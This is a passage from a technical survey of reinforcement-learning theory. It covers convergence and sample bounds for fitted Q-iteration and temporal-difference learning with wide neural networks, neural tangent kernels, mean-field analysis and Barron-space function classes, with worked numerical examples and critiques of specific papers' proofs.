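The first version ended with three open tasks: removing the need for a generative model, extending the method to deeper networks, and analysing how the choice of patterns affects the error. Two of the three authors took up the first task in *On the Global Convergence of Natural Actor-Critic with Two-layer Neural Network Parametrization* (Gaur, Bedi and colleagues, 2023). An actor-critic method adjusts a policy, the actor, using an estimate of its Q-function, the critic. Here the critic is the same two-layer network, again trained through the convex program with sampled patterns, but its data come from following the current policy. The stated sample complexity is Õ(ε^(−4)(1 − γ)^(−4)), and a table comparing the result with earlier work lists its assumption on the decision process as "None".

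*Closing the Gap* (Gaur, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to critics of any depth and to continuous actions, and states a rate of Õ(ε^(−3)). It still divides the critic's error into approximation, sampling and optimisation, but replaces the convex program with gradient steps and a projection that keeps the critic's weights within a fixed distance of their random starting point. This method has no patterns to sample, so the paper makes no progress on the third task beyond the first paper.

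## Wide networks trained by gradient descent

In practice, Q-networks learn by gradient descent on the ordinary non-convex loss. This training can be analyzed when the network is very wide, because each neuron then moves so little that the network behaves like a linear model with fixed random features. Each FQI regression then has an explicit solution, and when there is only one action, the eigenvalues of one matrix determine whether the iteration converges.

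### Linearising the network around its start

Cai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima*, use the network

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ b_i · max(u_i · x, 0), summed over i = 1, …, m,

with inputs of length 1. Each b_i is 1 or −1 at random and stays fixed. Each u_i starts as a random Gaussian vector with mean squared length 1, and training changes only these vectors.

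The gradient of f(x) with respect to u_i is b_i x/√m if neuron i is active at x, and zero otherwise. Suppose m is 10,000 and half the neurons are active. Moving each active neuron by only 0.02 in the direction b_i x raises f(x) by 5,000 · 0.02/100 = 1, because the small changes add up. In general, changing the output by a fixed amount requires moving each neuron by a distance of order 1/√m.

The network is non-linear in the u_i only because neurons switch on and off. A neuron can switch at x only if u_i · x was initially closer to zero than the distance the neuron has since moved. With d = 4, m = 10,000 and a movement of 0.01 per neuron, about 160 neurons (1.6%) can switch. Each changes f(x) by at most 0.0001 compared with a network that never switches, so the total effect is at most 0.016, and it shrinks as 1/√m. Cai and colleagues allow the movement to be spread unevenly across neurons.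 If B bounds the combined length of all the movements, their bound on the mean squared gap between the two networks is of order B³/√m.

Ignoring the switches gives a function that is linear in the weights:

f̂(x) = (1/√m) Σ b_i · (u_i · x), summed over the neurons that were active at x at the start.

The inner product of its gradients at two inputs x and z is x · z times the share of neurons active at both. As m grows, this approaches

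K(x, z) = (x · z) · (π − θ)/(2π),

where θ is the angle between x and z. K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK) of this network. It does not depend on the random draw of the weights, and in the limit it stays constant during training.

Now train on inputs X with targets y, using very small steps. Each weight moves against the sum of the errors times the gradients, so the outputs on the data follow df/dt = −K(X, X)(f − y). If the matrix K(X, X) is invertible, every error decays to zero exponentially. If the network also starts at the zero function, which pairing neurons of opposite sign can arrange, training ends at

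f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y.

Many functions fit the targets exactly. Gradient descent selects the one with the smallest norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of K. This space is the set of functions that a kernel method using K can represent with finite norm.

### Fitted Q-iteration with a kernel

Take a problem with one action and a fixed batch of transitions from inputs X to successors X', with rewards r. Let v hold the current predictions at the successors. The targets are r + γv, and putting them into the formula above gives the next predictions at the successors:

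v ← A(r + γv), with A = K(X', X) K(X, X)⁻¹.

Each round multiplies the deviation from a fixed point by γA. The iteration therefore converges from every starting point exactly when the spectral radius of γA, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1.

If every successor is itself a data point, the rows of K(X', X) are rows of K(X, X). A then has a single 1 in each row and zeros elsewhere, so it copies the target of the data point that matches each successor. This map cannot increase the largest error, so the iteration contracts by γ. With several actions, the same argument works if the data contain every action at every successor state. FQI then becomes exact value iteration on the recorded transitions. But with an exact fit, the limit is computed as if each recorded transition were certain. If the only sample of "good, keep" in the engine example shows the engine wearing out,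 the limit for that action is the value it would have if the engine always wore out.

The iteration can diverge when successor states are outside the data, as the single-transition example showed for inputs of different lengths. When all inputs have the same length, the kernel has a constant diagonal and cannot amplify a single value, so one transition cannot cause divergence, but two can. In an example with two transitions, four states lie on the unit circle at −30°, 0°, 30° and 60°. The data contain a transition from 0° to −30° and one from 30° to 60°. The states at −30° and 60° are absorbing and give no reward, so their true values are 0.

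Relative to K(x, x), the kernel is 0.722 at an angle of 30° and 0.333 at 60°. This gives

A = [ 1.004, −0.391 ; −0.391, 1.004 ].

Each fit multiplies any difference between the two successor values by (0.722 − 0.333)/(1 − 0.722) = 1.395, because it extrapolates the slope between the two data points. At γ = 0.9, the factor per round is 1.256. With rewards of 0.01 and −0.01, the predictions at the outer states reach about 51 and −51 after 30 rounds. This happens with infinite width, exact regression and a deterministic environment. If the batch also includes the transitions from the two outer states, every successor is a data point and the iteration converges.

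### Temporal-difference learning with wide networks

Most convergence theorems for wide Q-networks concern temporal-difference (TD) learning, a close relative of FQI. TD learning takes one gradient step per transition, treating the target as a constant, and then computes the next target from the updated network. Unlike FQI, it does not use a frozen copy of the network or an inner regression.

Cai and colleagues first analyse the evaluation of a fixed policy π. They draw independent transitions from the stationary distribution of π, and an appendix extends the analysis to dependent data. If a step takes the weights outside a ball of radius B around their starting point, the algorithm moves them back into it. It returns the average of the weights over T steps.

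The proof tracks the distance from the weights to a solution W* of the linearised problem. Let Δ be the difference between the current linearised function and the solution, and Δ' its value at the next state and action. The expected update moves towards W* at a rate of

E[Δ²] − γE[ΔΔ'] ≥ (1 − γ)E[Δ²].

The inequality holds because Δ and Δ' have the same mean square under the stationary distribution. So as long as the function is wrong, the weights get closer to the solution on average, apart from sampling noise and linearisation error. With a step size of order 1/√T, the mean squared distance from the solution is at most

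16(B² + σ²)/((1 − γ)²√T) + O(B³ m^(−1/2) + B^(5/2) m^(−1/4)),

where σ² bounds the variance of the update and is of order B². With exact expected updates, the first term falls as 1/T.

The "global optima" in the title minimise the projected Bellman error, the mean squared gap between Q and ΠT^π Q, where Π projects onto the linearised networks in the ball. This error is zero whenever Q = ΠT^π Q, even if Q is far from Q^π. As with other convex classes under stationary sampling, the solution's distance from Q^π is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the distance from Q^π to the class. As m grows, the class approaches a set of functions that differ from the starting network by an RKHS function of norm at most B, so in this limit TD learning recovers Q^π if Q^π belongs to that set.

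Because K(x, x) = ½, a radius of B lets the linearised output move at most B/√2 from its initial value. At γ = 0.9 with rewards up to 1, Q-values can reach 10, so B must be about 14. For a mean squared error of 0.01, the first term then requires about 10¹⁵ transitions, even without σ². With its unspecified constants set to 1, the width term requires about 3·10¹⁹ neurons. These numbers mainly show how loose the bounds are.

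### The maximum in Q-learning

Q-learning takes the greedy next action, so Δ and Δ' no longer have the same mean square. Cai and colleagues therefore add an assumption about the exploration policy. For some κ > 0 and any two functions f and g in the linearised class,

E[(f(S, A) − g(S, A))²] ≥ (γ + κ)² · E[(max_a f(S, a) − max_a g(S, a))²].

Under this assumption and with independent samples, the error again falls as 1/√T, and the limit solves Q = ΠTQ. They call the assumption strong but know of no weaker one, even for linear Q-learning.

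The assumption also conflicts with the need for a rich function class. Suppose f and g differ only for one action a, in a small group of states where a is greedy for both. The right-hand side includes the full difference, while the left-hand side includes it only when the exploration policy takes a. The assumption thus requires the policy to take a with probability above γ² in those states. At γ = 0.9 this threshold is 0.81, which two actions in the same state cannot both exceed. The assumption therefore fails for a class that can adjust each action's value separately, and a class without that flexibility may be far from Q*. Policy evaluation has no such conflict, so a richer class only helps there.

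Xu and Gu (2019), in *A Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Learning with Neural Network Function Approximation*, do not require independent samples. Their data come from a single trajectory of a fixed policy, and the state distribution along it approaches its limit exponentially fast. The network can have any number of ReLU layers, and the algorithm again keeps the weights in a ball around their initial values. To handle the maximum in the Q-learning target, they apply the covariance condition of Melo and colleagues to the gradient features. Their version uses a factor of cγ² for some c > 1 and replaces the greedy action with the one whose value is largest in absolute terms.

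They state this as a strict inequality, which an overparameterised network on a finite problem cannot satisfy. When the network has more parameters than there are state-action pairs, some nonzero change in the weights leaves every linearised Q-value the same, so both sides are zero. A non-strict inequality avoids this problem.

With β = 1 − 1/√c, high probability over the initial weights, and constants omitted, the mean squared distance from the projected solution, averaged over T steps, is at most of order

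1/√T + τ log(T/δ) log T/(β²√T) + √(log m · log(T/δ))/(β m^(1/6)),

where τ is the mixing time and δ the allowed failure probability. The bound concerns the error in Q, although the abstract describes the result as finding the optimal policy.

### Does the bound grow with the number of iterations?

This bound does give a sample complexity, although Gaur and colleagues conclude that it doesn't because it can become infinite as the number of iterations increases. At fixed width, the last term grows without limit, but only as the square root of log T. With δ = 0.01, going from a million iterations to a trillion raises it by 32%. A wider network can offset this through the factor m^(1/6) in the denominator, and in this example a network about six times as wide is enough. In general, the term vanishes if m grows faster than (log T)³, up to logarithmic factors in m. For any target accuracy, one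 can therefore choose the width and then a finite number of samples.

The required width is a more serious drawback. A mean squared error of ε requires a width m of order ε^(−6), which is 10¹² for ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

There is also a gap in the step from the projected solution f* to Q*. Xu and Gu take ΠT to be a contraction with factor γ and conclude that f* is within 1/(1 − γ) times the distance from Q* to the class. Their covariance condition does make ΠT contract in the mean-square norm, with factor 1/√c, but only for functions in the class, and Q* may be outside it. Comparing f* with ΠQ*, which is in the class, repairs the argument:

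‖f* − ΠQ*‖ ≤ (1/√c) · ‖f* − ΠQ*‖ + γe.

Here e is the root mean square, over next states, of the largest error of ΠQ* over actions. So f* is within γe/β of ΠQ*. The repaired guarantee requires a good approximation of Q* at every action, including actions the data-collecting policy rarely takes.

In Xu and Gu's scaling, the radius of the ball shrinks as 1/√m and the gradient of the output grows as √m, so the linearised function can move only a bounded distance from its initialisation, however wide the network is. Their conclusion that the method converges to Q* as m goes to infinity therefore holds only if the linearised function can reach Q*.

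### A faster rate on finite problems

In *An Improved Finite-time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, Ke, Wen and Zhang (2024) reduce the number of samples needed from about ε^(−2) to Õ(ε^(−1)) for a mean squared error of ε beyond the function class's approximation error.

In an overparameterised network, many weight vectors give the same linearised function. Ke and colleagues separate the directions in weight space that change the function on the sampled pairs from those that do not. They then compare the current weights with a solution that has the same component in the irrelevant directions and changes as the weights change. In the relevant directions, the average squared change of the function is at least λ_0 times the squared change of the weights, where λ_0 is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the average outer product of the gradients. This curvature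 permits step sizes proportional to 1/t at step t and an error that falls as 1/T over T steps.

The same analysis covers policy evaluation and, with a covariance condition, Q-learning. The condition is non-strict, so overparameterisation no longer rules it out. The theorem assumes an activation function with a smooth derivative, such as GeLU, so it does not cover ReLU.

| | Cai and colleagues | Xu and Gu | Ke and colleagues |
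|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Independent, stationary | One trajectory | One trajectory |
| Network | Two-layer ReLU | Deep ReLU | Deep, smooth activation |
| Weights kept in a ball | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Width for squared error ε | ε^(−4) | ε^(−6) | ε^(−2) |
| Samples for squared error ε | ε^(−2) | ε^(−2) | ε^(−1) |
| Error bound applies to | Averaged weights | Average over steps | Final weights |
| Limit | Projected solution | Projected solution | Projected solution |

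The faster rate depends on λ_0, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue, staying above a positive constant as the width grows. The non-zero eigenvalues add up to the average of K(x, x), which is a constant. If each of N state-action pairs contributes a separate eigenvalue, λ_0 is at most that constant divided by N. The bound contains 1/λ_0², so the number of samples it requires grows at least as N², even though a table would have only N entries to estimate.

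On a continuous state space, the eigenvalues of a kernel with infinitely many independent features get arbitrarily close to zero, so no positive λ_0 works at every large width. Ke and colleagues support the assumption with experiments in which the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero eigenvalue levels off as the network widens. But for continuous environments they first map the states to a fixed grid, which makes N finite. The ε^(−1) rate is therefore best read as applying to a fixed finite problem.

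### Target networks and overparameterisation together

Kernel FQI, unlike TD learning, freezes the targets until the fit is complete. *Target Networks and Over-parameterization Stabilize Off-policy Bootstrapping with Function Approximation* (Che, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) studies the effect of freezing targets in linear models with more parameters than data. It compares updating both sides of the TD equation with freezing the target side for a period. According to the summary in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026), TD learning with periodic target updates converges to an optimal solution on the training data under mild assumptions. This result does not extend to deep networks.

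The two-state example shows why neither ingredient is enough alone. At γ = 0.9 with equal sampling, FQI with the class (w, 2w) diverged even though it freezes its targets.

Now add a second parameter, so that the two values are w and 2w + z. The model can fit any pair of values. Without a frozen target, small expected TD steps change the two values at a rate of −M times their current size, where M is proportional to

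K(I − γP) = [ 1, −0.7 ; 2, −1.3 ].

Here K is the matrix of inner products between the two states' features, and P maps both states to the second, their common successor. The eigenvalues of M sum to a negative number, so the values spiral outwards. This happens for every γ above 6/7, even though the model can represent every function on the two states. If the algorithm instead freezes the targets and fits them exactly before updating them, A equals P because both successors are data points, and the error shrinks by a factor of γ in every round.

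The benefit depends on how long the target stays frozen, because updating it after every small step brings back the unstable dynamics. It also depends on the data. In the example with four states on the circle, Q-iteration diverges even with frozen targets and an overparameterised model, because the batch lacks transitions from the successor states.

### Changing batches with frozen targets

The kernel recursion assumes that each round trains to completion on one fixed batch. St-Arnaud and colleagues solve the case where the batches change and training on each one stops after a finite time. Let Q_b be the function when batch X arrives, and y the targets from a frozen earlier copy. After training on the batch for a time t, an infinitely wide network computes

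Q(x) = Q_b(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (I − exp(−tK(X, X))) (y − Q_b(X)).

As t grows, the exponential vanishes and the network fits the new targets exactly. If the batch is fixed and the network starts from zero, this is the kernel FQI step. If the batches change, the fitted function still depends on the previous one, so the order of the batches matters.

For example, consider the kernel on the circle with two inputs 30° apart, each in its own batch. If predictions start at zero, fitting the first input to 1 raises the prediction at the second to 0.722. Fitting the second to 0 then lowers the prediction at the first to 0.479, which undoes more than half of the earlier fit. If the algorithm alternates between the two batches while the targets stay frozen, the remaining error shrinks by a factor of 0.52 per cycle and the network eventually fits both. If the targets change after every batch, each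 new target includes the errors caused by this interference.

Their training procedure deals with this by holding the replay buffer fixed for several batches before collecting new data. Within each phase, the time spent on each batch decreases, as in ordinary stochastic gradient descent. They tested the formula in place of a Q-network on a grid world where an agent must pick up a key and unlock a door. The training loss rose whenever new data arrived and soon fell back to nearly zero.

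A low training loss shows that the function fits its current targets, but the targets may be wrong. St-Arnaud and colleagues derive stability from the strong convexity of each regression, which does not constrain the eigenvalues of γA. The diverging example on the circle satisfies their assumptions. Their two-layer kernel, which corresponds to training the output weights as well, gives a growth factor of 1.49 per round at γ = 0.9 instead of 1.26.

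The formula applies to deterministic environments and infinitely wide networks. The computation it requires grows with the square of the number of past batches, since every earlier correction contributes to each new prediction. St-Arnaud and colleagues also use the formula for exploration. They encode the rules of the grid world as constraints and use an optimisation solver to find the state-action pair with the highest predicted value. After 1,000 learning steps on an 8 × 8 grid, this raised the average score of DQN from 0.0 to 0.10, and that of a variant with a softened maximum from 0.74 to 1.02.

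### Letting the features move

In all these results, the random initialisation sets the features. Training changes how they are combined but does not adapt them to the problem. This follows from the factor 1/√m in the network. With a factor of 1/m, the weight vectors of the 5,000 active neurons in the first example must each move by 2 to raise the output by 1, although their typical length is only 1. The active sets then change substantially, and linearisation fails.

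Mean-field analysis handles this case by describing the network as a probability distribution over neurons. As m grows, the output approaches the average of b · max(u · x, 0) over a distribution ρ of the pairs (b, u), and training changes ρ. The output is non-linear in the weights of each neuron but linear in ρ. The analysis uses this linearity where the NTK analysis uses linearity in the weights.

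Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020) apply this approach to two-layer networks in *Can Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Learn Representation?*. They prove that TD learning and Q-learning converge to the global minimum of the projected Bellman error, at a rate slower than exponential, and that the features converge to the optimal ones. In the NTK regime, the features stay where they started.

The mean-field analysis is less closely tied to networks of practical size. It tracks a distribution over neuron parameters as it changes continuously, which corresponds to infinitely many neurons and infinitely small steps. Small differences between this flow and a finite network can compound, so standard estimates of the gap grow exponentially with training time and do not show that polynomial width is enough, as the NTK theorems do. Scaling the network's output by a/m, with a between 1 and √m, gives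 intermediate cases in which each neuron moves by about 1/a. A larger a makes linearisation more accurate but limits how much the network can learn its features.

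## Sample bounds free of the state dimension: kernel and Barron spaces

A very wide two-layer network can be described by the distribution of its neurons. The functions it can represent form a kernel space if this distribution is fixed, and the larger Barron space if it can vary. Each space has a norm, and when the Bellman images have bounded norms, FQI has sample bounds that do not involve the state dimension d.

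### One kernel space for each distribution of neurons

Take inputs x of length 1 and write a network of unlimited width as

f(x) = E[ b(u) · max(u · x, 0) ],

where u is a random unit vector with distribution π and b(u) is its output weight. For a fixed π, the neurons define the kernel

k_π(x, z) = E[ max(u · x, 0) · max(u · z, 0) ].

The RKHS of a kernel k consists of the sums Σ c_i k(x_i, ·), which have squared norm Σ c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j), and their limits. For k_π, the squared norm ‖f‖_π² is also the smallest E[b(u)²] among weight functions b that produce f. The Barron norm ‖f‖_B is the smallest E|b(u)| among all pairs of b and π that produce f.

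E, Ma and Wu (2019), in *The Barron Space and the Flow-induced Function Spaces for Neural Network Models*, prove that Barron space is the union of these kernel spaces over all π. A mean absolute value is at most a root mean square, so ‖f‖_B ≤ ‖f‖_π and every kernel space lies inside Barron space. Conversely, suppose weights b under π produce f, with E|b(u)| = R. We can multiply each neuron's probability by |b(u)|/R and change its weight to R or −R, matching the sign of b(u). This leaves f unchanged and makes the root mean square of the weights R. The Barron norm is therefore the smallest kernel norm over all distributions of neurons.

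For example, let f(x) = 3 max(u_1 · x, 0) − max(u_2 · x, 0). If π gives the two neurons equal probability, their weights are 6 and −2 and the kernel norm is √20, or about 4.47. If π gives u_1 probability 3/4 and u_2 probability 1/4, the weights are 4 and −4 and the norm falls to 4, which is the Barron norm.

### The cost of a single neuron

A single neuron max(w · x, 0) with ‖w‖ = 1 has Barron norm 1, because π can put all its probability on w. Bach (2014) points out in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* that such a neuron generally lies outside the RKHS of a fixed kernel.

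The uniform distribution on the sphere shows why. To imitate the neuron, b has to imitate a spike at w. Spherical harmonics play the role on the sphere that sines and cosines play on a circle, and we can cut off the expansion of the spike at some degree. The squared kernel norm then equals the number of harmonics that contribute. In ten dimensions this gives:

| Highest degree | Share of the neuron's mean square missed | Kernel norm |
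|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6% | 8 |
| 4 | 0.53% | 27 |
| 6 | 0.25% | 71 |
| 8 | 0.14% | 156 |
| 10 | 0.08% | 304 |

The norm grows without limit as the approximation improves. A rough approximation still needs only a small norm in this example, since a quadratic function captures over 98% of the mean square. Other neurons are harder to approximate. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (2019) shows that, for Gaussian inputs and a target neuron with a suitable bias, fixed random features need either exponentially many neurons or exponentially large weights, although ordinary gradient training can learn a single neuron quite easily.

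### Why neither error bound contains d

A network of finite width approximates a Barron function by sampling. Choose π so that every weight is R or −R, where R = ‖f‖_B, and draw m neurons independently. At each x, the average of their outputs has mean f(x). Each term is at most R in absolute value, so the variance of the average is at most R²/m. This holds at every x, so the expected mean squared error under any input distribution is also at most R²/m, and at least one draw does no worse than the expectation. Some network of width m therefore has a mean squared error of at most

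‖f‖_B² / m.

The dimension does not appear because the variance of an average depends only on the size and number of its terms.

The number of samples needed for regression depends on the Rademacher complexity, which is at most 2R/√n for the functions with Barron norm at most R. This complexity is the expected maximum, over these functions f, of the average of ξ_i f(x_i), where the ξ_i are random signs and the x_i are the inputs. The average is linear in f, so a single neuron of weight R or −R attains the maximum. Standard inequalities then remove the ReLU and introduce a factor of 2, so the complexity is at most 2R times the expected length of the average of the vectors ξ_i x_i. The mean squared length of this average vector is 1/n in any dimension, because the signs are independent and the inputs have length 1.

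The choice of norm affects the bound slightly. E and colleagues work on the unit cube and measure input weights by the sum of their absolute values. Their bound, 2R · √(2 ln(2d)/n), rises by only 82% as the dimension d grows from 10 to 10,000.

Bounding the norm also excludes the rapidly alternating functions that made Gaur and colleagues' theorem vacuous. If a function alternates between 0 and Q_max at N points along a segment of length 1, its slope must reverse at nearly every point, so its Barron norm is at least about 2Q_max N². For functions of bounded norm, the error bound R²/m holds under every distribution.

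### How the transitions keep Bellman images in the space

Long and colleagues use these bounds to analyse FQI over H steps without discounting. They assume a finite action set, rewards between 0 and 1, and a simulator. The algorithm works backwards from the last step. At step h it draws n state-action pairs from a distribution ν_h and fits a separate network of width m for each action by minimising

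(half the mean squared error) + λ · (largest path norm over the actions).

The path norm of a network, (1/m) Σ |b_j|‖u_j‖, is the finite-width counterpart of the Barron norm. The algorithm clips predictions to the range of possible returns, and λ is of order H√(|A|/n).

Their main assumption bounds the Barron norms of the reward and the transition density as functions of the current state x. For each action a, the reward has norm at most B_r. The next state x' has a density p(x, a, x') relative to some reference distribution ρ, and this density has norm at most B_p for each fixed x'.

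These conditions control every target that FQI can produce. If V(x') is the largest clipped Q-value at x', the target function is

r(x, a) + ∫ p(x, a, x') V(x') dρ(x').

The integral is a weighted sum of functions of x, each with norm at most B_p, and the weights V(x') lie between 0 and H. By the triangle inequality, the target has norm at most B_r + HB_p. V need not be a Barron function, which matters because the maximum over actions can make V complicated even when the Q-functions are simple. The condition on the transitions therefore gives approximate Bellman completeness, with an error of order (B_r + HB_p)/√m.

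Suppose a machine has d sensor readings between 0 and 1. Its next readings come from one of two fixed distributions, "normal" and "fault", and the probability of a fault is

q(x) = 2 · max(w · x − ½, 0),

where w · x is a weighted average of the readings. In the norm of E and colleagues, q has norm at most 3. With the even mixture of the two distributions as reference, each has a density of at most 2, so B_p is at most 2 + 2 · 3 = 8. This bound is the same for ten sensors and ten thousand, and the learner does not need to know w.

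In *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2023), Long and Han study how restrictive such assumptions are. With finitely many features, T maps every bounded function to a combination of them with controlled coefficients exactly when the process is a linear Markov decision process, meaning that its rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features. They prove a similar equivalence for an RKHS, but for Barron space they know only sufficient conditions, such as the one on densities.

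### Policy error, samples and width

Let κ_h be the largest root mean square, over policies, of the density ratio between the state-action pairs at step h and ν_h. Long and colleagues combine these concentrability coefficients into κ = (1/H²) Σ hκ_h. With high probability, the expected return of the final policy falls short of the optimum by at most

Õ( κH³ ( |A|^(1/4) n^(−1/4) + m^(−1/2) ) ),

averaged over the starting distribution and with B_r and B_p treated as constants. The exponent ¼ comes from taking a square root twice. The Rademacher bound makes the mean squared error of each regression of order n^(−1/2), and the policy loss depends on its square root.

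If ε is the policy loss, solving for n and m gives, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

n = κ⁴ H¹² |A| / ε⁴ samples per step, and m = κ² H⁶ / ε² neurons per action.

Halving the error therefore takes 16 times the data and four times the width. With H = 10, two actions, κ = 1 and ε = 1 (a tenth of the largest possible return), these formulas give 2·10¹² samples per step and a million neurons per action.

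Such a network is wide but not overparameterised. In ten dimensions it has about 22 million parameters across both actions, far fewer than the number of samples. Making it wider does not worsen the bound, because the estimation error depends on the path norm, not the number of parameters.

Long and colleagues prove the same rate for kernel regression, without the width term, but their result requires the rewards and transition densities to lie in one RKHS chosen in advance. In the sensor example, the kernel would have to represent a neuron whose direction w is unknown.

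### Limits on the exponent and on maximum-norm guarantees

The rate n^(−1/4) is close to the best possible for regression in high dimensions. Long and colleagues use known results on kernel eigenvalues to show that no estimator can guarantee a root-mean-square error below the order of n^(−(d+2)/(4d+2)) when the target lies in the unit ball of the RKHS for uniformly distributed neurons and each observation has standard normal noise. The same limit applies to the unit ball of Barron space, which contains this kernel ball. An error of ε thus takes at least about ε^(−3.5) samples in ten dimensions and ε^(−3.94) in a hundred. These limits apply to a single regression rather than the policy loss, and the dependence on H and |A| may still be improvable.

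The analysis uses mean-square error because a guarantee on the maximum error would bring back the curse of dimensionality. Suppose a learner sees the exact values of a function at n points. However it chooses them, the unit ball of the RKHS contains a function that is zero at all n points but reaches at least

(λ_(n+1) + λ_(n+2) + …)^(1/2)

somewhere else, where λ_1, λ_2, … are the eigenvalues of the kernel in decreasing order. This function and its negative produce the same data, so no estimate can be close to both.

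Long and colleagues summarise the sample complexity as ε^(−d), but their stated rates omit the square root. Including it gives about ε^(−2(d−1)) samples for the NTK and ε^(−2(d−1)/3) for the uniform neuron kernel. Barron space therefore needs at least as many samples as the uniform neuron kernel. Ignoring constants, the two rates give 10¹⁸ and 10⁶ samples for ε = 0.1 and d = 10. With the same ε and d = 100, the smaller number rises to 10⁶⁶.

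The same hidden functions make optimistic exploration fail, because it guides the agent with an upper bound on every Q-value. If all observed values are zero, a valid upper bound must lie above every function in the ball that vanishes at the samples. Long and Han show that the average gap between the upper bound and the true function is at least λ_(n+1) + λ_(n+2) + … in the worst case. The action set has to be small for the same reason. With a single state, one step and actions on a high-dimensional sphere, the learner has to find the maximum of an unknown function, and that maximum may be a narrow peak between the samples.

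A small action set is not always enough. Long and Han's perturbational complexity measures the difficulty of problems with known transitions and an unknown reward in the unit ball of a function space. Data from ν determine the reward up to some function g that is small in mean square under ν. This error matters if a policy can reach states where g is large on average. For mean-square accuracy η, let Δ(η) be the largest such average under the best choice of ν. With n noisy reward samples, every algorithm has a worst-case error of at least Δ(n^(−1/2))/12 in estimating the optimal return. In Barron space or an RKHS, fitting the reward and planning with it achieves a policy loss of order HΔ(n^(−1/4)), up to logarithmic factors. If the density ratios have root mean square at most C, then Δ(η) is at most Cη, which gives the familiar n^(−1/4) rate.

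In one example, the states lie on a sphere, the starting state is uniformly distributed, and two actions rotate the state by a small angle in opposite directions. The reward lies in the RKHS of the Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − z‖). Even though the learner knows the dynamics and has only two actions, no bound of the form C_d H^α n^(−β), with α and β positive and independent of d, holds for Δ(n^(−1/2)) at every rotation angle.

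### Exploration without a simulator

Liu, Viano and Cevher (2022), in *Understanding Deep Neural Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning via ε-Greedy Exploration*, study an agent that collects its own data over T episodes. It explores with probability p and otherwise acts greedily. Before each episode, it refits its Q-functions to samples from a replay memory. They assume that the Bellman operator maps every Q-function with values between 0 and H into a Barron ball of fixed radius, which the density condition above would ensure.

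Exploration provides the coverage that other analyses assume through concentrability. If exploratory actions are uniform, the agent takes each action with probability at least p/|A|, so any other policy reaches a state-action pair at step h at most (|A|/p)^h times as often. The bound replaces h with a problem-dependent constant K between 1 and H. K is small when frequent rewards guide the agent and can be as large as H when rewards are sparse.

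With width of order √T and a suitable p, the regret, which is the total shortfall from the optimal return over all episodes, is at most

Õ( H^((K+4)/(K+2)) · T^((2K+3)/(2K+4)) ).

The exponent of T is below 1, so the average shortfall per episode goes to zero, but slowly. Reaching an average shortfall of ε takes about ε^(−(2K+4)) episodes. Halving ε takes 64 times as many episodes for K = 1 and about 17 million times as many for K = 10.

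The full bound contains a factor of (log d)^(1/4), which grows by 41% as the state dimension d rises from 10 to 10,000. The required width is of order √T, where T is the number of episodes, compared with T¹³ in an earlier NTK result that Liu and colleagues cite. For a thousand episodes, √T is about 32 and T¹³ is 10³⁹. The proof assumes that samples from the replay memory are independent and that every regression reaches its global minimum.

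### Finding the regression minimiser

Long and colleagues also assume an exact minimiser, which is realistic for a kernel. The ridge regression coefficients are (K + λnI)⁻¹y, where K is the kernel matrix on the data, and solving this linear system takes time polynomial in n.

Barron regression has no comparable method. Long and Han note that nobody knows how to compute the estimator efficiently. Bach builds the network by repeatedly adding the neuron that best fits the current residual, but finding that neuron is NP-hard for ReLUs. He also tried convex relaxations that run in polynomial time, but their guarantees require a number of samples exponential in d.

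The convex program of Pilanci and Ergen penalises Σ |α_j|‖u_j‖, which is the path norm up to scaling. It therefore gives an exact solution to nearly the same regression, which differs only in the clipping and the maximum over actions in the penalty. The sample bound does not depend on the dimension, but the method's computing time is still exponential in d when the data have full rank.

### Dimension inside the norm

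The bounds contain no explicit d, but B_r, B_p and κ can all depend on it. If the Gaussian noise in the earlier example (standard deviation 0.1 in a ten-dimensional unit cube) is centred on the current state, the transition density relative to the uniform distribution peaks at about 10⁶. A function's Barron norm is at least its largest absolute value, so B_p is at least 10⁶.

Another reference distribution would not help. Every point x' in the cube is the centre of the noise for some current state, so the transition density there reaches 10⁶. B_p times the reference density must be at least this large throughout the cube, but the reference density integrates to at most 1 over the cube.

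A Fourier bound from E and colleagues limits how much the shape of the density can add. For a Gaussian bump of height 1 and width 0.1 in ten dimensions, the Barron norm is at most about 13,500, and this bound grows only as d². B_p therefore lies between 10⁶ and about 1.4·10¹⁰, and its exponential growth in d comes from the height of the density.

When B_p is large, the required number of samples grows in proportion to B_p²κ⁴. In this example, the noise makes B_p large enough to multiply that number by at least 10¹² compared with B_p = 1. If some policy can gather the states near one point, the root-mean-square density ratio at the next step is about 179, and its fourth power contributes another factor of about 10⁹. Long and colleagues prove that a suitable sampling distribution keeps κ below |A|²B_p, but this bound also grows with the dimension.

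The peak density ratio depends on how many directions of the current state carry over to the next. If only two of the ten coordinates carry over and the others are drawn from a fixed distribution at every step, the reference distribution can include that fixed distribution, and the ratio peaks at 16. In the sensor example, the next state depends on the current one only through the probability of a fault, so the number of sensors did not matter.

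These bounds get worse as the noise decreases. In ten dimensions, halving the noise's standard deviation multiplies the peak density by 1,024. In the deterministic limit, the next state has no density relative to any reference distribution unless the reachable states are countable, and concentrability usually fails too. Long and colleagues list deterministic and nearly deterministic problems as an open case.

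B_r can itself depend on the state dimension d. Suppose the agent earns 1 within a distance r < 1 of a target, nothing beyond distance 1, and an intermediate amount in between. *Optimal bump functions for shallow ReLU networks* (2022) shows that every such reward function has a Barron norm exponential in d, even though its height is only 1. A second hidden layer avoids this exponential growth. The first layer can approximate the distance from the target and the second can apply the cut-off, so the sum of squared weights grows only as d^(1/3).

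## Smooth and compositional targets: rates that depend on dimension

Barron bounds keep the dimension out of the exponent by limiting a norm, which can be exponential in d. Other results assume only that the Bellman images are smooth. Smoothness is easier to relate to a physical system, but the number of samples grows exponentially with d unless the images have further structure.

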